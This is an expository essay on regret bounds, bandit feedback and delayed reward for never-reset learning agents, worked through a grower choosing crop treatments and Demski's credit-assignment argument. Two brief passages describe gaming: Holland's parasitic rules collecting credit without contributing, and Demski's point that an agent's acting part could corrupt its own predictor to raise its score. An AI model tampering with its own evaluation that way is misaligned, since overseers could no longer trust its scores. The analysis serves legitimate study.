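# Fast feedback and delayed reward in learning guarantees for agents that are never reset

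## What a learning guarantee promises, and three ways reward can be late

A learning guarantee is a theorem about an agent that starts out ignorant of its surroundings. It limits how much worse the agent will do, over a given period, than the best strategy in a stated class. Theorists prove such theorems in online learning, which studies decisions made one after another as data arrive, and in the neighbouring field of reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Most of the proofs concern agents that quickly find out how each choice turned out. They don't fit well when an agent is never reset and its choices may bring rewards long after it makes them, and researchers disagree about how much of the guarantee such an agent can keep.

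In these theories, the agent takes an action and receives an observation at each time step. Its history is the list of all its actions and observations so far. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) builds the other notions from histories. An environment is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. An agent is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible action, so it is mathematically the same as a policy, the field's word for a strategy. Reward is a number that depends on the latest action and the observation that followed it.

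Since the observation may depend on the whole history, the reward at a given step may have little to do with the action taken at that step. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore point out a related difference from supervised learning. The agent sees its immediate reward and next state, but is not told which action would have been best in the long run.

Every morning, a grower picks treatment A or treatment B for her crop. Her choice on day 12 pays off on day 32. These dates come from *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an essay on how learners connect actions with rewards. Before separating the ways a payoff can be late, we start with a grower who sees each result the same evening.

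### Regret

Regret is the total reward of the best strategy in the comparison class minus the learner's own total. The comparison class is the set of strategies against which the theorem measures the learner. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write it out for the simplest class, in which each strategy repeats one option forever. In slightly different notation:

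R(T) = maxᵢ Σₜ x(i, t) − Σₜ x(cₜ, t)

Here x(i, t) is the reward that option i gives at step t, cₜ is the option the learner chose, and both sums run from step 1 to step T. If the grower would have got 520 kilos over a hundred days by using A every day, 610 by using B every day, and 580 with her own mixture of the two, her regret is 30 kilos. To calculate this, she would need every day's figure for both treatments, but she may have only one figure per day. The theorems bound regret even though the learner may never observe it.

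Whether a regret of 30 kilos after 100 days is good depends on how regret grows with the number of days, T. If it grows in proportion to T, at 0.3 kilos a day, the grower falls behind the best treatment as fast on day 10,000 as on day 10, and whatever she has learned has not reduced her daily shortfall. If it grows like the square root of T, it might be 10 kilos after 100 days and 100 kilos after 10,000, so the average shortfall drops from 0.1 to 0.01 kilos a day and continues towards zero. *Online Learning* (2019), a textbook, calls an algorithm "no-regret" if, against every fixed competitor, its regret divided by T tends to zero or below.

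A guarantee can also promise that the agent will eventually behave optimally. Kaelbling and colleagues find such a proof reassuring but of no practical use, since an agent that quickly reaches 99 percent of the optimum may be preferable to one that is certain to reach the optimum but learns slowly. A guarantee can instead promise fast convergence, but an algorithm can converge quickly and still lose a lot of reward on the way. Regret includes those losses because it counts every mistake, whenever the agent makes it.

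In its strongest form, the bound also requires no assumptions about how the rewards are generated. *Online guarantees and AI control* contrasts this online guarantee, which holds for any sequence, with the "batch" guarantee, under which a predictor does well on new cases drawn from the same distribution as its training cases. Real conditions usually drift after training, so the batch guarantee usually stops applying once the predictor is in use.

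That guarantee is general, but its value depends on the comparison class. Suppose the weather changes every few months, and each treatment works in half of the seasons. The best fixed treatment is then mediocre, and a grower with no regret against it may be mediocre too. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi raise the same problem with shifting rewards and point to the larger class of all strategies that change option at most S times. Guarantees also exist for that class, but with larger regret.

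### Seeing every option, or only the chosen one

How fast regret has to grow depends on what the learner sees after each choice. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, separates three cases by example. An investor who buys one stock in the morning can read off in the evening how every other stock did: full feedback. A news site that shows a visitor one headline learns whether the visitor clicked on that headline and nothing about the others. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandits of the casino. A shop that sells a song at some price learns that the customer would also have paid any lower price, which is partial feedback in the strict sense. (Many writers call anything short of full feedback partial.)

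With full feedback the standard method is exponential weighting. The learner keeps a running total for every option and picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of η times its total, where η is a small number that sets how strongly the learner reacts. For N options with rewards between 0 and 1, regret is then at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term comes from starting without knowing which option is best, and it shrinks when the learner reacts strongly. The second comes from overreacting to single days. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two equal, and the bound becomes √((T/2) ln N). The result comes from a 2006 book by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi; *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it in this form. A learner that does not know T in advance can decrease η over time. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011)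 gives a bound of √(T ln N) for that variant.

With bandit feedback, the running totals have gaps. Exp3, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi present it, fills them with estimates. It counts losses instead of rewards, which makes no substantive difference. If the learner picked an option with probability p and lost ℓ, Exp3 enters ℓ/p for that option and zero for all the others. The estimate is right on average, because p times ℓ/p is ℓ, but it is noisy, because an option with a small p occasionally gets a very large entry. This noise multiplies the second term of the bound by a factor of order N, to ηTN/2, and the best choice of η now gives a bound of √(2TN ln N). Audibert and Bubeck later removed the logarithm.

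No learner can do much better than √(TN). At least one option gets at most T/N trials, which is too few for any learner to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + √(N/T). A learner that misses the better coin loses √(N/T) per step, or √(TN) over the run. The survey's exact lower bound is √(TN)/20.

For T = 10,000 steps, leaving out constants, the two growth rates compare as follows.

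| Options N | Every option seen: √(T ln N) | Only the chosen one seen: √(TN) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 141 |
| 1,000 | 263 | 3,162 |
| 1,000,000 | 372 | 100,000 |

The last entry guarantees nothing, because with rewards between 0 and 1 no learner can lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 steps. Bringing the average shortfall down to ε takes on the order of (ln N)/ε² steps when the learner sees the reward of every choice, and N/ε² when it sees only the reward of its own. *Online guarantees and AI control* finds a similar contrast with a rougher argument. Its bound is logarithmic in the size of the class when the learner can evaluate strategies it is not using, and linear when the learner has to try each one.

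Regret can still be small when the class is large. The grower might compare herself with a thousand different rules for choosing between A and B (by rainfall, by season, by the look of the leaves), and each evening's result bears on every rule that would have made the same choice. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) settled the best possible regret for K actions and N strategies, which is of order √(TK log(N/K)). For two treatments, a thousand rules and 10,000 days, that comes to about 350, much closer to 263 than to 3,162.

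### Episodes, and a life without them

Much of reinforcement learning simplifies the agent's problem by dividing its experience into episodes. An episode is a stretch of interaction that starts from a reset and whose rewards depend on nothing outside it, such as one game of chess or one playthrough of an Atari game. If a chess program wins after forty moves, the win comes long after the opening but still within the episode. The programmer can score the whole strategy by its result, reset the board and try another, so learning doesn't require finding out which move won the game.

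In non-episodic, or lifelong, learning there is one stream of experience and no reset. *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives the case of an animal learning about its surroundings, which cannot divide its days into stretches that have nothing to do with each other. A learner in that position faces credit assignment in full: it has to work out which of its actions caused a given reward. (The essay itself uses the term more broadly, for turning any feedback into a better strategy.)

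An agent whose life has no natural end also needs a rule for adding up its rewards, since a plain sum may be infinite. Discounted reward multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. Average reward is the mean over the first h steps as h grows without limit. The two rules can lead to different choices, as Kaelbling and colleagues show with three routes that start paying at different times. The first route earns the most over the next five steps, with 6 against 0 for each of the others. Discounted at γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. The third has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step.

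For the grower the choice decides how much day 32 matters on day 12. At γ = 0.9 a kilo twenty days off counts for about 0.12 of a kilo today; at γ = 0.99 it counts for 0.82. A heavy discount therefore makes the problem of late reward shrink, but only by declaring that the grower hardly cares about it. Theorists who do want a patient agent let γ approach 1. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* defines learning in those terms: a set of environments is learnable if some family of strategies, one for each γ, has regret that goes to zero in every one of them as γ goes to 1. (The regret here is scaled so that it cannot exceed 1.)

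Average reward goes further and is unaffected by any finite stretch of bad results, as long as the agent can recover from it. That suits a learner, which has to make mistakes early on. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses average reward, under a limit on computation, as the objective for agents that learn throughout their lives. It concludes that forgetting information that never becomes relevant again does such an agent no serious harm. A mistake does lower average reward if it leads the agent into a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which high reward is no longer possible.

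### Three versions of day 32

"The payoff comes twenty days later" can describe at least three situations, and the grower's position on the evening of day 32 differs in each.

In the first case, only the report is late. The yield of the crop she treated on day 12 depends on that treatment and on nothing she did before or after. The report reaches her twenty days later, on day 32, and gives the treatment date and the yield, 7 kilos. She checks her notes, finds that she used B that day, and enters 7 kilos under B. If she chose at random, with probability one half for each treatment, she can divide the yield by that probability, as Exp3 does, and enter 14 instead. Her records that evening are then exactly those that a grower who made the same choices but got same-day results would have had on the evening of day 12. She still lacks the outcomes of her last twenty choices, from day 13 to day 32,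 and she had to make those choices without the results that were still on their way. She also cannot tell what A would have yielded on day 12, but she could not have told that from same-day results either.

The merged report leaves out the dates. Crops ripen at different speeds, several are ready on the same day, and she gets only one weight for the day's harvest. Suppose the 18 kilos of day 32 come from the crops treated on days 10, 12 and 15, that she used A on days 10 and 15 and B on day 12, and that no crop can yield more than 10 kilos. The three yields may have been 9, 0 and 9, which would make A far better, or 4, 10 and 4, which would make B better. In practice she would not even know which three days contributed to the total. She still knows her own total reward to the kilo, so she has the second half of the regret formula. But she cannot estimate the first half, because she has no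 single yield to enter under either treatment. She could use A for a season and then B for a season and compare the two totals, but that would give her one crude comparison, whereas dated slips would have given her hundreds of entries.

When the consequence is late, she still records every yield the same evening under the right date, but the treatment also changes the soil and so affects later yields. Suppose A yields 5 kilos on the day she uses it, while B yields only 4 but leaves something in the soil that adds 3 kilos to the yield twenty days later. She has used A every day except day 12, when she used B and entered 4 kilos under B. On day 32 she uses A and enters 8 kilos under A, although 3 of them come from using B on day 12. Both entries are accurate, and both make A look better. Yet using B every day would yield 7 kilos a day after the first twenty days, compared with 5 for A.

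She can compute the average yields of A and B on the soil she had, but she can't tell from her record what day 32 would have yielded if she had chosen differently on day 12, or what a whole year of B would yield. She might notice day 12 here because it stands out in such a simple record. If she had switched back and forth between A and B, any earlier day could have affected the yield on day 32, and she would need some idea of how soil works to tell which ones did.

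The regret formula fails here. A yields one kilo more than B on any given soil, so a grower who always uses A has zero regret, even though she gives up two kilos a day. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that regret is ambiguous when rewards react to past choices, because a rival who had stuck to one option might have faced different rewards from those the learner faced. The usual fix is policy regret, which credits the rival with what it would have earned by following its own strategy from the start.

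An actual farm would have all three kinds of delay at once, as would most settings in which an agent acts for years. They need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, dating the slips turns a merged report into a late one, but it does not help with the soil.

### The fast feedback assumption

None of the bounds above lists prompt feedback as a condition, because the protocol already assumes it. In Slivkins's version, the agent picks an option and observes its reward before the next round begins. Practical methods often favor prompt feedback too. Temporal-difference learning, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, gives most credit to recent experience and exponentially less to older experience. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2024) calls this one of the key assumptions of the method TD(λ).

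The fast feedback assumption is that the agent observes the objective affected by an action within a delay τ that is small compared with the length T of its life. In the late report, the assumption fails only if twenty days is a long time for this grower. In the merged report, she observes the objective but not which action affected it. In the late consequence, an action keeps affecting the objective through the soil after she has closed the day's accounts.

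*The Credit Assignment Problem* suggests that a learner must either rely on an assumption that ties rewards to actions, such as episodes, or learn a model of its world and use it to work out what caused what. The essay leaves open whether having to make this choice is a fundamental obstacle. Is fast feedback necessary for a learning guarantee when an agent is never reset, or would a weaker condition be enough?

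## The view that learning to act needs feedback soon after the action

In his essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, argues that an agent can't learn to act from rewards alone. He thinks it also needs either an assumption that ties rewards to actions or a learned model. He calls the central part of his argument intuitive and conjectural, and it serves mainly as a challenge to find a counterexample. Demski considers several candidates himself, and one of them, policy gradient, led him to partly withdraw his claim.

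### Why prediction is easier to learn than action

Suppose the grower also forecasts the weather. She gives rain a 70 percent chance and it rains, so she knows that a higher number would have been better. She can also score any other forecast for that day, including forecasts from methods she has never used. In Demski's terms, prediction has a gradient, meaning the learner can tell from the feedback which way to adjust. A Bayesian learner gives more weight to the hypotheses under which the outcome was more likely, and a neural network shifts its output towards the outcome.

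She gets no such correction for her treatments. When she gets 7 kilos on day 32, she can't tell which morning's choice produced them. Even with a dated slip, she couldn't tell whether 7 kilos is a good result, because she never sees what the other treatment would have yielded that day. Demski concludes that a learner has to take its gradient from a problem that already has one, by first learning to predict how much reward to expect and then adjusting its strategy to fit those predictions. He calls the need for this indirect method the gradient gap.

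An offline learner doesn't face the gap, because it can keep restarting and search for the strategy with the highest total reward. Simulators make restarting easy, and much of what researchers call model-free learning relies on them. Demski regards that as cheating for his purposes, since a simulator gives the learner a good model of the environment.

The argument has to rest on the first reason, the missing link between reward and action. Not observing the rewards of the other options doesn't rule out a guarantee, since the bandit algorithm Exp3 doesn't observe them either and still has one, though it is weaker. Unlike the grower, Exp3 gets the reward for each choice before making the next one.

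John Holland's classifier systems, an AI design from the 1970s, ran into this problem. They were collections of small rules that gave each other credit for useful work. When a rule earned credit, it passed part of it back to the rules that had activated it. *The Credit Assignment Problem* recounts how parasitic rules exploited this scheme by activating useful rules and collecting credit without contributing anything. A rival school instead scored whole sets of rules by their overall performance, but this ruled out learning during a single run. Backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, later solved the problem of passing credit back through a chain, but it has to start from an error at the end of the chain, and the grower doesn't have one.

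Demski accepts that evolution, an apparent counterexample, improves strategies without predicting anything, and explains that each genome's reproductive success is already the gradient. An animal can't use that gradient to learn within its own lifetime, because the gradient works through the animal's death.

Demski also sees a drawback to his own conclusion. If an agent learns to act from its predictions, the part that acts must not be able to tamper with the part that predicts. Otherwise, the acting part could improve its score by corrupting the forecasts. The agent therefore needs a protected layer that optimizes for accuracy beneath a layer that optimizes for reward. Demski finds this split inelegant and impractical, because a real agent has to decide which predictions are worth the computing time.

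### Trials that get longer and longer

In *Optimal Direct Policy Search*, Glasmachers and Schmidhuber designed a learner with no model. The design assumes that some computable strategy is best. The learner tries one strategy after another, gives each more and longer trials over time, and spends a growing share of its time on whichever has done best so far. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes this as cutting life into episodes again, but making them longer and longer so that they have less and less to do with each other.

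The farm with the slow soil shows why the length of a trial matters. Treatment A yields 5 kilos a day and B yields 4, but each use of B adds 3 kilos to the harvest twenty days later. Used continuously, B is therefore better by two kilos a day. Suppose the grower alternates between trials of A and trials of B, each lasting L days, where L is at least 20. B starts on soil that A has left poor, so it averages 7 − 60/L kilos a day. A starts on soil that B has enriched, so it averages 5 + 60/L. With 40-day trials, A averages 6.5 and B averages 5.5. Even without noise in the harvest, B comes out ahead only if trials last more than 60 days, which is three times the soil's delay.

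A learner that keeps lengthening its trials will eventually pass 60 days, without knowing that it needs 60. It then gets the right answer, provided that the effects of earlier treatments on the soil fade. If some third treatment poisoned the field permanently in one season, it would affect every later trial. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber therefore also assume ergodicity, which means roughly that the environment keeps returning to the same situations whatever the agent did before. Demski calls the method "incredibly dumb" compared with AIXI, an idealized learner that weighs every computable model of its environment.

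### A learner that sets its own evaluation dates

He thinks better of an earlier design by Schmidhuber, from *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*. Here the strategy itself decides when its next evaluation will take place. On that date the learner compares the average reward since its last change of strategy with the average over its whole life. If the recent average is lower, it undoes the change and goes back to the earlier strategy. (Demski asks the reader to imagine a person who responds to every rough period by getting amnesia back to the point before it began.)

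The grower has used A for years and now switches to B. If the new strategy schedules its evaluation after 15 days, it has averaged 4 kilos against a lifetime average of 5, and she drops it. After 30 days the two averages are about equal, and after 60 days B is ahead with an average of 6. The learner drops strategies that schedule their evaluation too early and keeps a good strategy that allows enough time, so nobody has to tell it about the twenty days. According to *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the design needs no episodes or ergodicity, only an environment that rewards good strategies reliably enough for them to pass their own evaluations.

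That is still an assumption, and Demski gives a simple case in which it fails. In any environment, we can subtract t from the reward at step t. This subtraction is the same for every strategy, so it doesn't change their ranking or their regret. But the recent average reward is now always well below the lifetime average. At an evaluation on day T, Schmidhuber's learner keeps a change of strategy only if it raises the daily reward by more than about T/2, which is some 500 kilos on day 1,000. The learner therefore rejects every improvement, while AIXI would learn to predict the decline.

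Rewards that fall without limit are odd, and most learning guarantees exclude them by keeping rewards between 0 and 1, but the problem doesn't depend on an unlimited fall. If the farm's yield falls by one gram a day, a change has to add more than half a gram for every day of the grower's life so far to beat her lifetime average. From day 4,000 on, the two kilos that B adds are no longer enough. She could compare the new strategy with last year's average instead, but that requires an assumption about how fast the farm changes.

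### Crediting every earlier action

The main objection to Demski came from readers, who pointed to policy gradient methods. In these methods, a strategy assigns probabilities to actions, and each reward makes the actions before it more likely, in proportion to the reward's size. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, credits all the earlier actions without identifying which one earned the reward, and relies on the mistakes in assigning credit to cancel out.

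The part of the reward that doesn't depend on the grower's choice cancels out on average, so only the part that does has a lasting effect. Suppose she uses B with probability p, and a windfall of R kilos arrives whatever she does. On days when she has used B, the update moves her towards B by (1 − p)R. On days when she has used A, it moves her away from B by pR. The first happens a fraction p of the time and the second a fraction 1 − p, so on average the windfall doesn't move her at all. The same holds for a hailstorm that she couldn't have prevented. Demski illustrates this with a company that earned 100,000 this quarter, can't tell whether that is good, and gives the chief executive a fixed share of it anyway.

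Demski first answered that REINFORCE relies on episodes. Sutton and Barto's textbook defines it only for episodes, and he argued that a learner whose episode never ends isn't learning. A commenter then suggested crediting all earlier actions, with less weight on older ones. Demski initially saw these weights as a fixed and rather poor model of which actions matter. He later reasoned that wrongly punished actions should also be wrongly rewarded in the long run, so the method doesn't strongly depend on the weights being right. He called it a plausible counterexample to his claim. The commenter doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about the method, or about rival methods that learn without episodes.

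In the section on policy gradient in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski tentatively replies later that errors average out only if the agent gets into the same situation over and over, so the method seems to depend on ergodicity just as direct policy search does. He allows that real life may be ergodic, but the universe would end before it returned to its earlier situations.

He also says that crediting everything makes the estimates much noisier, without saying how much. One can work that out for the grower. Suppose the crops treated with B end up Δ = 2 kilos heavier than the others, and the harvest comes in as one unlabelled weight each day. The difference shows up on the twentieth day, but all she knows is that it shows up within twenty days. Each morning she tosses a coin to choose the treatment. For each day she adds up the harvests of that day and the next twenty, and subtracts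 the usual total. One of those 21 harvests contains the effect of that morning's choice. All of them vary for other reasons, each with variance σ², so the sum has variance 21σ². After n days, the difference between her average for B and her average for A has variance

4 × 21σ² / n

The sums overlap, but this doesn't matter here because the coin tosses are independent. To reduce the standard error to half of Δ, she needs n = 16 × 21σ²/Δ² days. If she could see each crop on its own, she would need 16σ²/Δ² days. In general, detecting a payoff difference Δ when the reward is mixed with τ others takes on the order of τσ²/Δ² trials, about τ times as many as when the learner sees the reward alone.

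With σ = 2 kilos and an average harvest of 6 kilos, her options compare as follows.

| What she credits to each morning's choice | Days until the standard error is 1 kilo |
|---|---|
| The yield of that crop alone | 16 |
| The next 21 harvests, minus their usual total | 336 |
| The next 21 harvests, with nothing subtracted | about 64,000 |
| Every later harvest, minus the usual total | never |

The third row shows the method the company uses with its chief executive. Each treatment gets credit for about 126 kilos whenever she uses it, and those large sums take about 175 years to cancel. She would eventually get the right answer without subtracting a usual total, which the field calls a baseline, but not within her lifetime.

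The last row supports Demski's remark about the episode that never ends. If every choice gets credit for all later harvests, then over a life of T days the average choice is credited with about T/2 harvests. The variance of her estimate is then 4 × (T/2)σ²/T, or 2σ², which does not depend on T. Her standard error stays at about 2.8 kilos however long she farms, which is more than the 2 kilos she is trying to detect. To learn anything, she has to stop crediting a choice after some number of days. Stopping after 21 days assumes that treatments act within that time, and if they took 30, the harvests she counts would never include the effect.

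So policy gradient without episodes answers Demski's claim that a learner needs a separate model, but it still needs a limit on how late an action's effects can arrive. A factor of 21 is tolerable for a grower who makes the same choice every morning, but an agent that rarely meets the same choice twice, and whose rewards arrive ten thousand steps after its actions, would gain very little from the method.

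With a simple model, she could avoid most of the factor. She could compare each day's harvest with the treatment she used that day, the day before, and so on back to twenty days earlier. That gives her 21 separate estimates, each with the noise of a single harvest. After 64 days the standard error of each estimate is half a kilo, so the real effect of 2 kilos at a lag of twenty days stands out from the rest. She has then learned something about how the farm works, as Demski would have her do.

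### Discounting as a preference and as an assumption

Demski's concession depended on how he interpreted the fading weights. He had first taken them as an assumption that actions mostly affect the rewards that come soon afterwards. He then took them to express how much the agent cares about later rewards, which an agent can't be mistaken about. He wrote that REINFORCE closes the gradient gap under this second interpretation.

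In the slow soil, it matters which reading is correct. Using B loses the grower 1 kilo today but gains her 3 kilos in twenty days. If the weights fade by a factor of 0.9 a day, those 3 kilos count for 0.36, which is less than the kilo lost, so the method settles on A. With a factor of 0.99 they count for 2.45, and the method settles on B. A is the right choice for her if 0.9 describes how little she cares about next month. But if she picked 0.9 as a guess about how quickly treatments work, A is a mistake that more experience won't correct, because the method never updates the weights.

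The preference reading removes the assumption, but a patient agent may then learn which action is better only long after the period it cares about. Fading weights limit the noise to that of about 1/(1 − γ²) harvests, where γ is the daily factor. This gives 5 harvests at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. In the example from the table, a grower with γ = 0.99 would need around 800 days for a standard error of 1 kilo, even if B's advantage showed up at once. On her first morning, she values a kilo from day 800 at only 0.0003 of a kilo.

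Making the grower more patient doesn't help. As γ approaches 1, the number of days she needs to learn grows in proportion to the number of days she cares about, so she spends the same share of them ignorant. Her scaled regret therefore doesn't go to zero, as learnability requires when the discount goes to 1. It could go to zero if her credit weights faded faster than her interest in the future, but the weights would then again be a guess about how soon consequences arrive. A better estimator might change these figures. With this one, the method avoids the charge of bias under Demski's second reading but has no guarantee for patient agents.

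One of Demski's readers wondered how people cope with delayed feedback, given that a book might turn out to be useful forty years after they read it. The reader answered that people discount later rewards, and that they also divide their lives into plans with a clear test at the end, such as walking to the store. Demski replied that studies of human choice find something like discounting in behavior, but are far from showing that people learn by giving more credit to recent actions.

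### Theories that supply the feedback

Formal guarantees mostly avoid the gradient gap by giving the learner the missing information. In the game that *Online guarantees and AI control* uses, the agent receives an input x in each round and answers with an output y. It then receives the payoff f(x, y) and learns the whole function f, which gives the payoff of every possible output. Because this is full feedback, neither of Demski's reasons applies in this game.

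The guarantee comes in two versions. The first compares the agent with other strategies on a fixed sequence of functions. The second, which is usually harder to obtain, allows each round's function to depend on the output in that round, as when an agent's action affects the person who will score it. Neither covers the slow-soil example, because both hold later rounds fixed when they compare strategies, and the grower's choice on day 12 changes the payoffs on day 32.

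The feedback doesn't have to be frequent. A classifier might see billions of images and be told the correct label for only a few thousand, and the guarantee still applies if the comparison class contains methods that learn from unlabelled data. But the classifier can't start labelling correctly before it has seen some labels, which *Online guarantees and AI control* treats as an unavoidable limit of online learning.

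Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) reach the same limit in *Understanding Trust*, where they study when an agent would want to rewrite itself. A property of an agent "tiles" if an agent that has it sees no reason to change it later. They prove, under several assumptions, that a certain kind of agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. One assumption is that each such action changes the agent's response to only one observation. They expect that this assumption can be relaxed a good deal, but not completely, because an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is: "it will not observe the consequences at finite time."

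They offer this as an intuition and don't prove it. It is also a stronger claim than the one about late reward. A reward that is twenty days late has fully arrived by day 32, but a permanent change keeps having effects, so the agent never sees them all. If the agent is impatient, discounting means the effects it hasn't seen soon stop mattering, but this helps less and less as γ approaches 1. The paper's theorems don't settle whether the intuition is right, because they cover what an agent prefers given its present beliefs, not how it came to hold them.

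Later work makes it harder to treat permanent changes as a special case. Demski (2026) explains in *Understanding Trust Project Update* that the first paper put self-modifying actions in a separate class, with known and certain effects. Its 2025 successor, *Communication & Trust*, gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation.

A different follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, does let the agent learn what a self-modification is worth. It keeps the limit of one changed response and the original paper's assumption that rewriting oneself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then giving the new response anyway. The agent can therefore find out how good a modification would be without making an irreversible change. For example, a robot could wave the soldering iron over its circuits without touching them, behave for a while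 as if it had changed, and stop if the rewards are disappointing.

The follow-up bases the learning itself on bounded inductive rationality, a theory that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer published in 2023. In each round the agent estimates the reward for its choice, makes the choice and receives a reward. Each competing hypothesis pairs a recommended action with a promised reward. The agent tests a hypothesis in some of the rounds and keeps a running total of the rewards minus the promises. If that total doesn't fall without limit, the agent must eventually expect at least as much from its own choices as the hypothesis promised. Its average reward must also keep up with its own estimates. If rewards were reported late, the agent would only have to update the total later. If a report merged several rewards, the agent couldn't update the total, because it couldn't compare any single reward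 with a promise.

The conditions in *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* also rule out late consequences. The agent has to see its rewards, and each combination of actions must have a fixed average reward. For the strongest result, that average has to be the same on every infinite set of rounds that the agent could pick out with a modest amount of computing. The farm fails this condition because the agent can easily pick out the days that come twenty days after a use of B, and A yields 8 kilos on those days but 5 on the rest.

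## The view that late reports cost only a bounded amount

An agent that follows bounded inductive rationality can wait for a late report, and research on delayed feedback shows how much it loses by waiting. The results cover the grower whose dated slips reach her after twenty days. They also cover the grower who gets a single weight for each day's harvest, if she has one extra piece of knowledge. Both growers learn more slowly because of the delay, but they keep a useful guarantee if the delay is short compared with their working lives.

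### Twenty-one notebooks

Suppose every slip takes exactly twenty days to arrive. The slip for day 12 comes on the evening of day 32, so the grower can use it from day 33. She uses 21 notebooks in turn, with notebook 1 on days 1, 22 and 43, notebook 2 on days 2, 23 and 44, and so on. In each notebook she runs a separate copy of a standard algorithm such as exponential weighting, and each morning she looks only at that day's notebook. When she opens notebook 12 again on day 33, the slip for day 12 is already in it. The same holds for every other notebook, so each copy runs as it would without any delay.

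With a delay of τ steps there are τ + 1 copies, and each makes T/(τ + 1) choices. If R(T) is the regret bound without delay, each copy has regret of at most R(T/(τ + 1)). The regret of the whole is no larger than the sum over the copies, because a rival that must use one treatment on all days can't earn more than a rival that may pick the best treatment for each notebook separately. So the total is at most

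(τ + 1) · R(T/(τ + 1))

For exponential weighting, R(T) = √((T/2) ln N), and the expression becomes √((τ + 1)(T/2) ln N), so the delay multiplies the bound by √(τ + 1). With T = 10,000 steps and N = 10 options, the bound is about 107 without delay and about 492 with τ = 20. With τ = 5,000, each copy makes only two choices and the bound is about 7,600, which is almost no guarantee because the learner can't lose more than 10,000 in total.

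Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed that splitting the sequence in this way minimizes worst-case regret when the learner sees the outcome for every option, even though each copy ignores 20 of every 21 slips. This is because rewards might change only once every 21 days. The grower would then learn nothing about each 21-day block until after her last choice in it, so her 10,000 days would amount to 476 rounds with stakes 21 times as high. The formula above gives the regret for exactly that game.

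The result also quantifies how fast feedback has to be. The lifetime a learner needs to reach a given average shortfall grows in proportion to the delay. With ten options, reducing the average shortfall to 0.05 per step takes about 460 steps without delay, 9,700 steps with τ = 20, and 2.3 million with τ = 5,000.

### Slips that take different times

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends the method to delays that vary. Each morning the grower uses a copy that isn't waiting for a slip, and she starts a new one only if all of them are waiting. The number of copies replaces τ + 1 in the bound, and it is one more than the largest number of slips ever outstanding at once.

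If one slip is posted each day and takes 20 days on average to arrive, about 20 slips are usually in the post. Over 10,000 days the number will sometimes rise well above that. For independent random delays, Joulani and colleagues' formula puts its expected maximum at no more than 67, which raises the regret bound from 107 to about 880. Any single delay can be arbitrarily long, provided the delays have a finite mean and don't depend on which treatment she chose.

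The same reasoning gives a bound even when the mean delay is infinite. Suppose the chance that a slip takes more than s days is 1/√(s + 1), so that one slip in ten takes more than 99 days and one in a hundred takes more than 9,999. About 200 slips would be outstanding on day 10,000 and about 2,000 on day 1,000,000. The number outstanding keeps growing, but its share of all slips falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Regret then grows roughly like T^(3/4), and the average shortfall still tends to zero, though more slowly than before. A few extremely late reports do little harm because the share still outstanding is what matters.

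### When rewards are random draws

The bounds so far hold for any sequence of rewards, including one an opponent picked to hurt the learner. Theorists call this the adversarial setting. Delay does much less harm if the yields of A are independent draws from one fixed distribution and those of B are independent draws from another.

In that case any slip for B is as good as any other, and Joulani and colleagues use this in a second method. The grower keeps a pile of unused slips for each treatment. Suppose a standard algorithm, designed for immediate results, picks B. If there is a slip on B's pile, she gives it to the algorithm at once, and the algorithm makes its next pick. If the pile is empty, she uses B every morning until a slip for B comes in. The algorithm therefore runs as it would with no delay, and the delay hurts her only through the extra mornings on which she repeats a treatment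 while waiting.

The regret of this method is at most the regret without delay plus, for each option, the gap between that option and the best one times the largest number of its slips outstanding at once. If B is 2 kilos better than A and every slip takes twenty days, she loses at most 40 kilos to the delay, however long she farms.

Joulani and colleagues also adapt UCB1, an algorithm that adds a bonus to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as that option is observed more often. When slips arrive late, the grower computes averages and bonuses from the slips she has. For yields of up to 10 kilos, a gap of 2 kilos and 10,000 days, the bound is about 3,690 kilos without delay. A delay of twenty days adds 40 kilos, or about one percent.

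Late reports multiply the grower's losses in the adversarial setting because an opponent can change which treatment is better just after each batch of slips arrives. When the yields come from fixed distributions, she is behind on her information only once.

### Later results for bandits

Joulani and colleagues proved that a multiplicative increase in regret was unavoidable, but only for full feedback. For bandits, the multiplicative bound turned out to be too pessimistic. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) credits Thune and colleagues with the optimal order of regret against an adversary, which is √(TK) plus the square root of the sum of all delays, where K is the number of options. If every delay is τ, the delays sum to τT.

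For T = 10,000 and τ = 20, leaving out constants, the bounds compare as follows.

| Options K | No delay: √(TK) | 21 separate copies: √(21TK) | Optimal order: √(TK) + √(20T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 141 | 648 | 589 |
| 10 | 316 | 1,449 | 763 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 14,491 | 3,609 |

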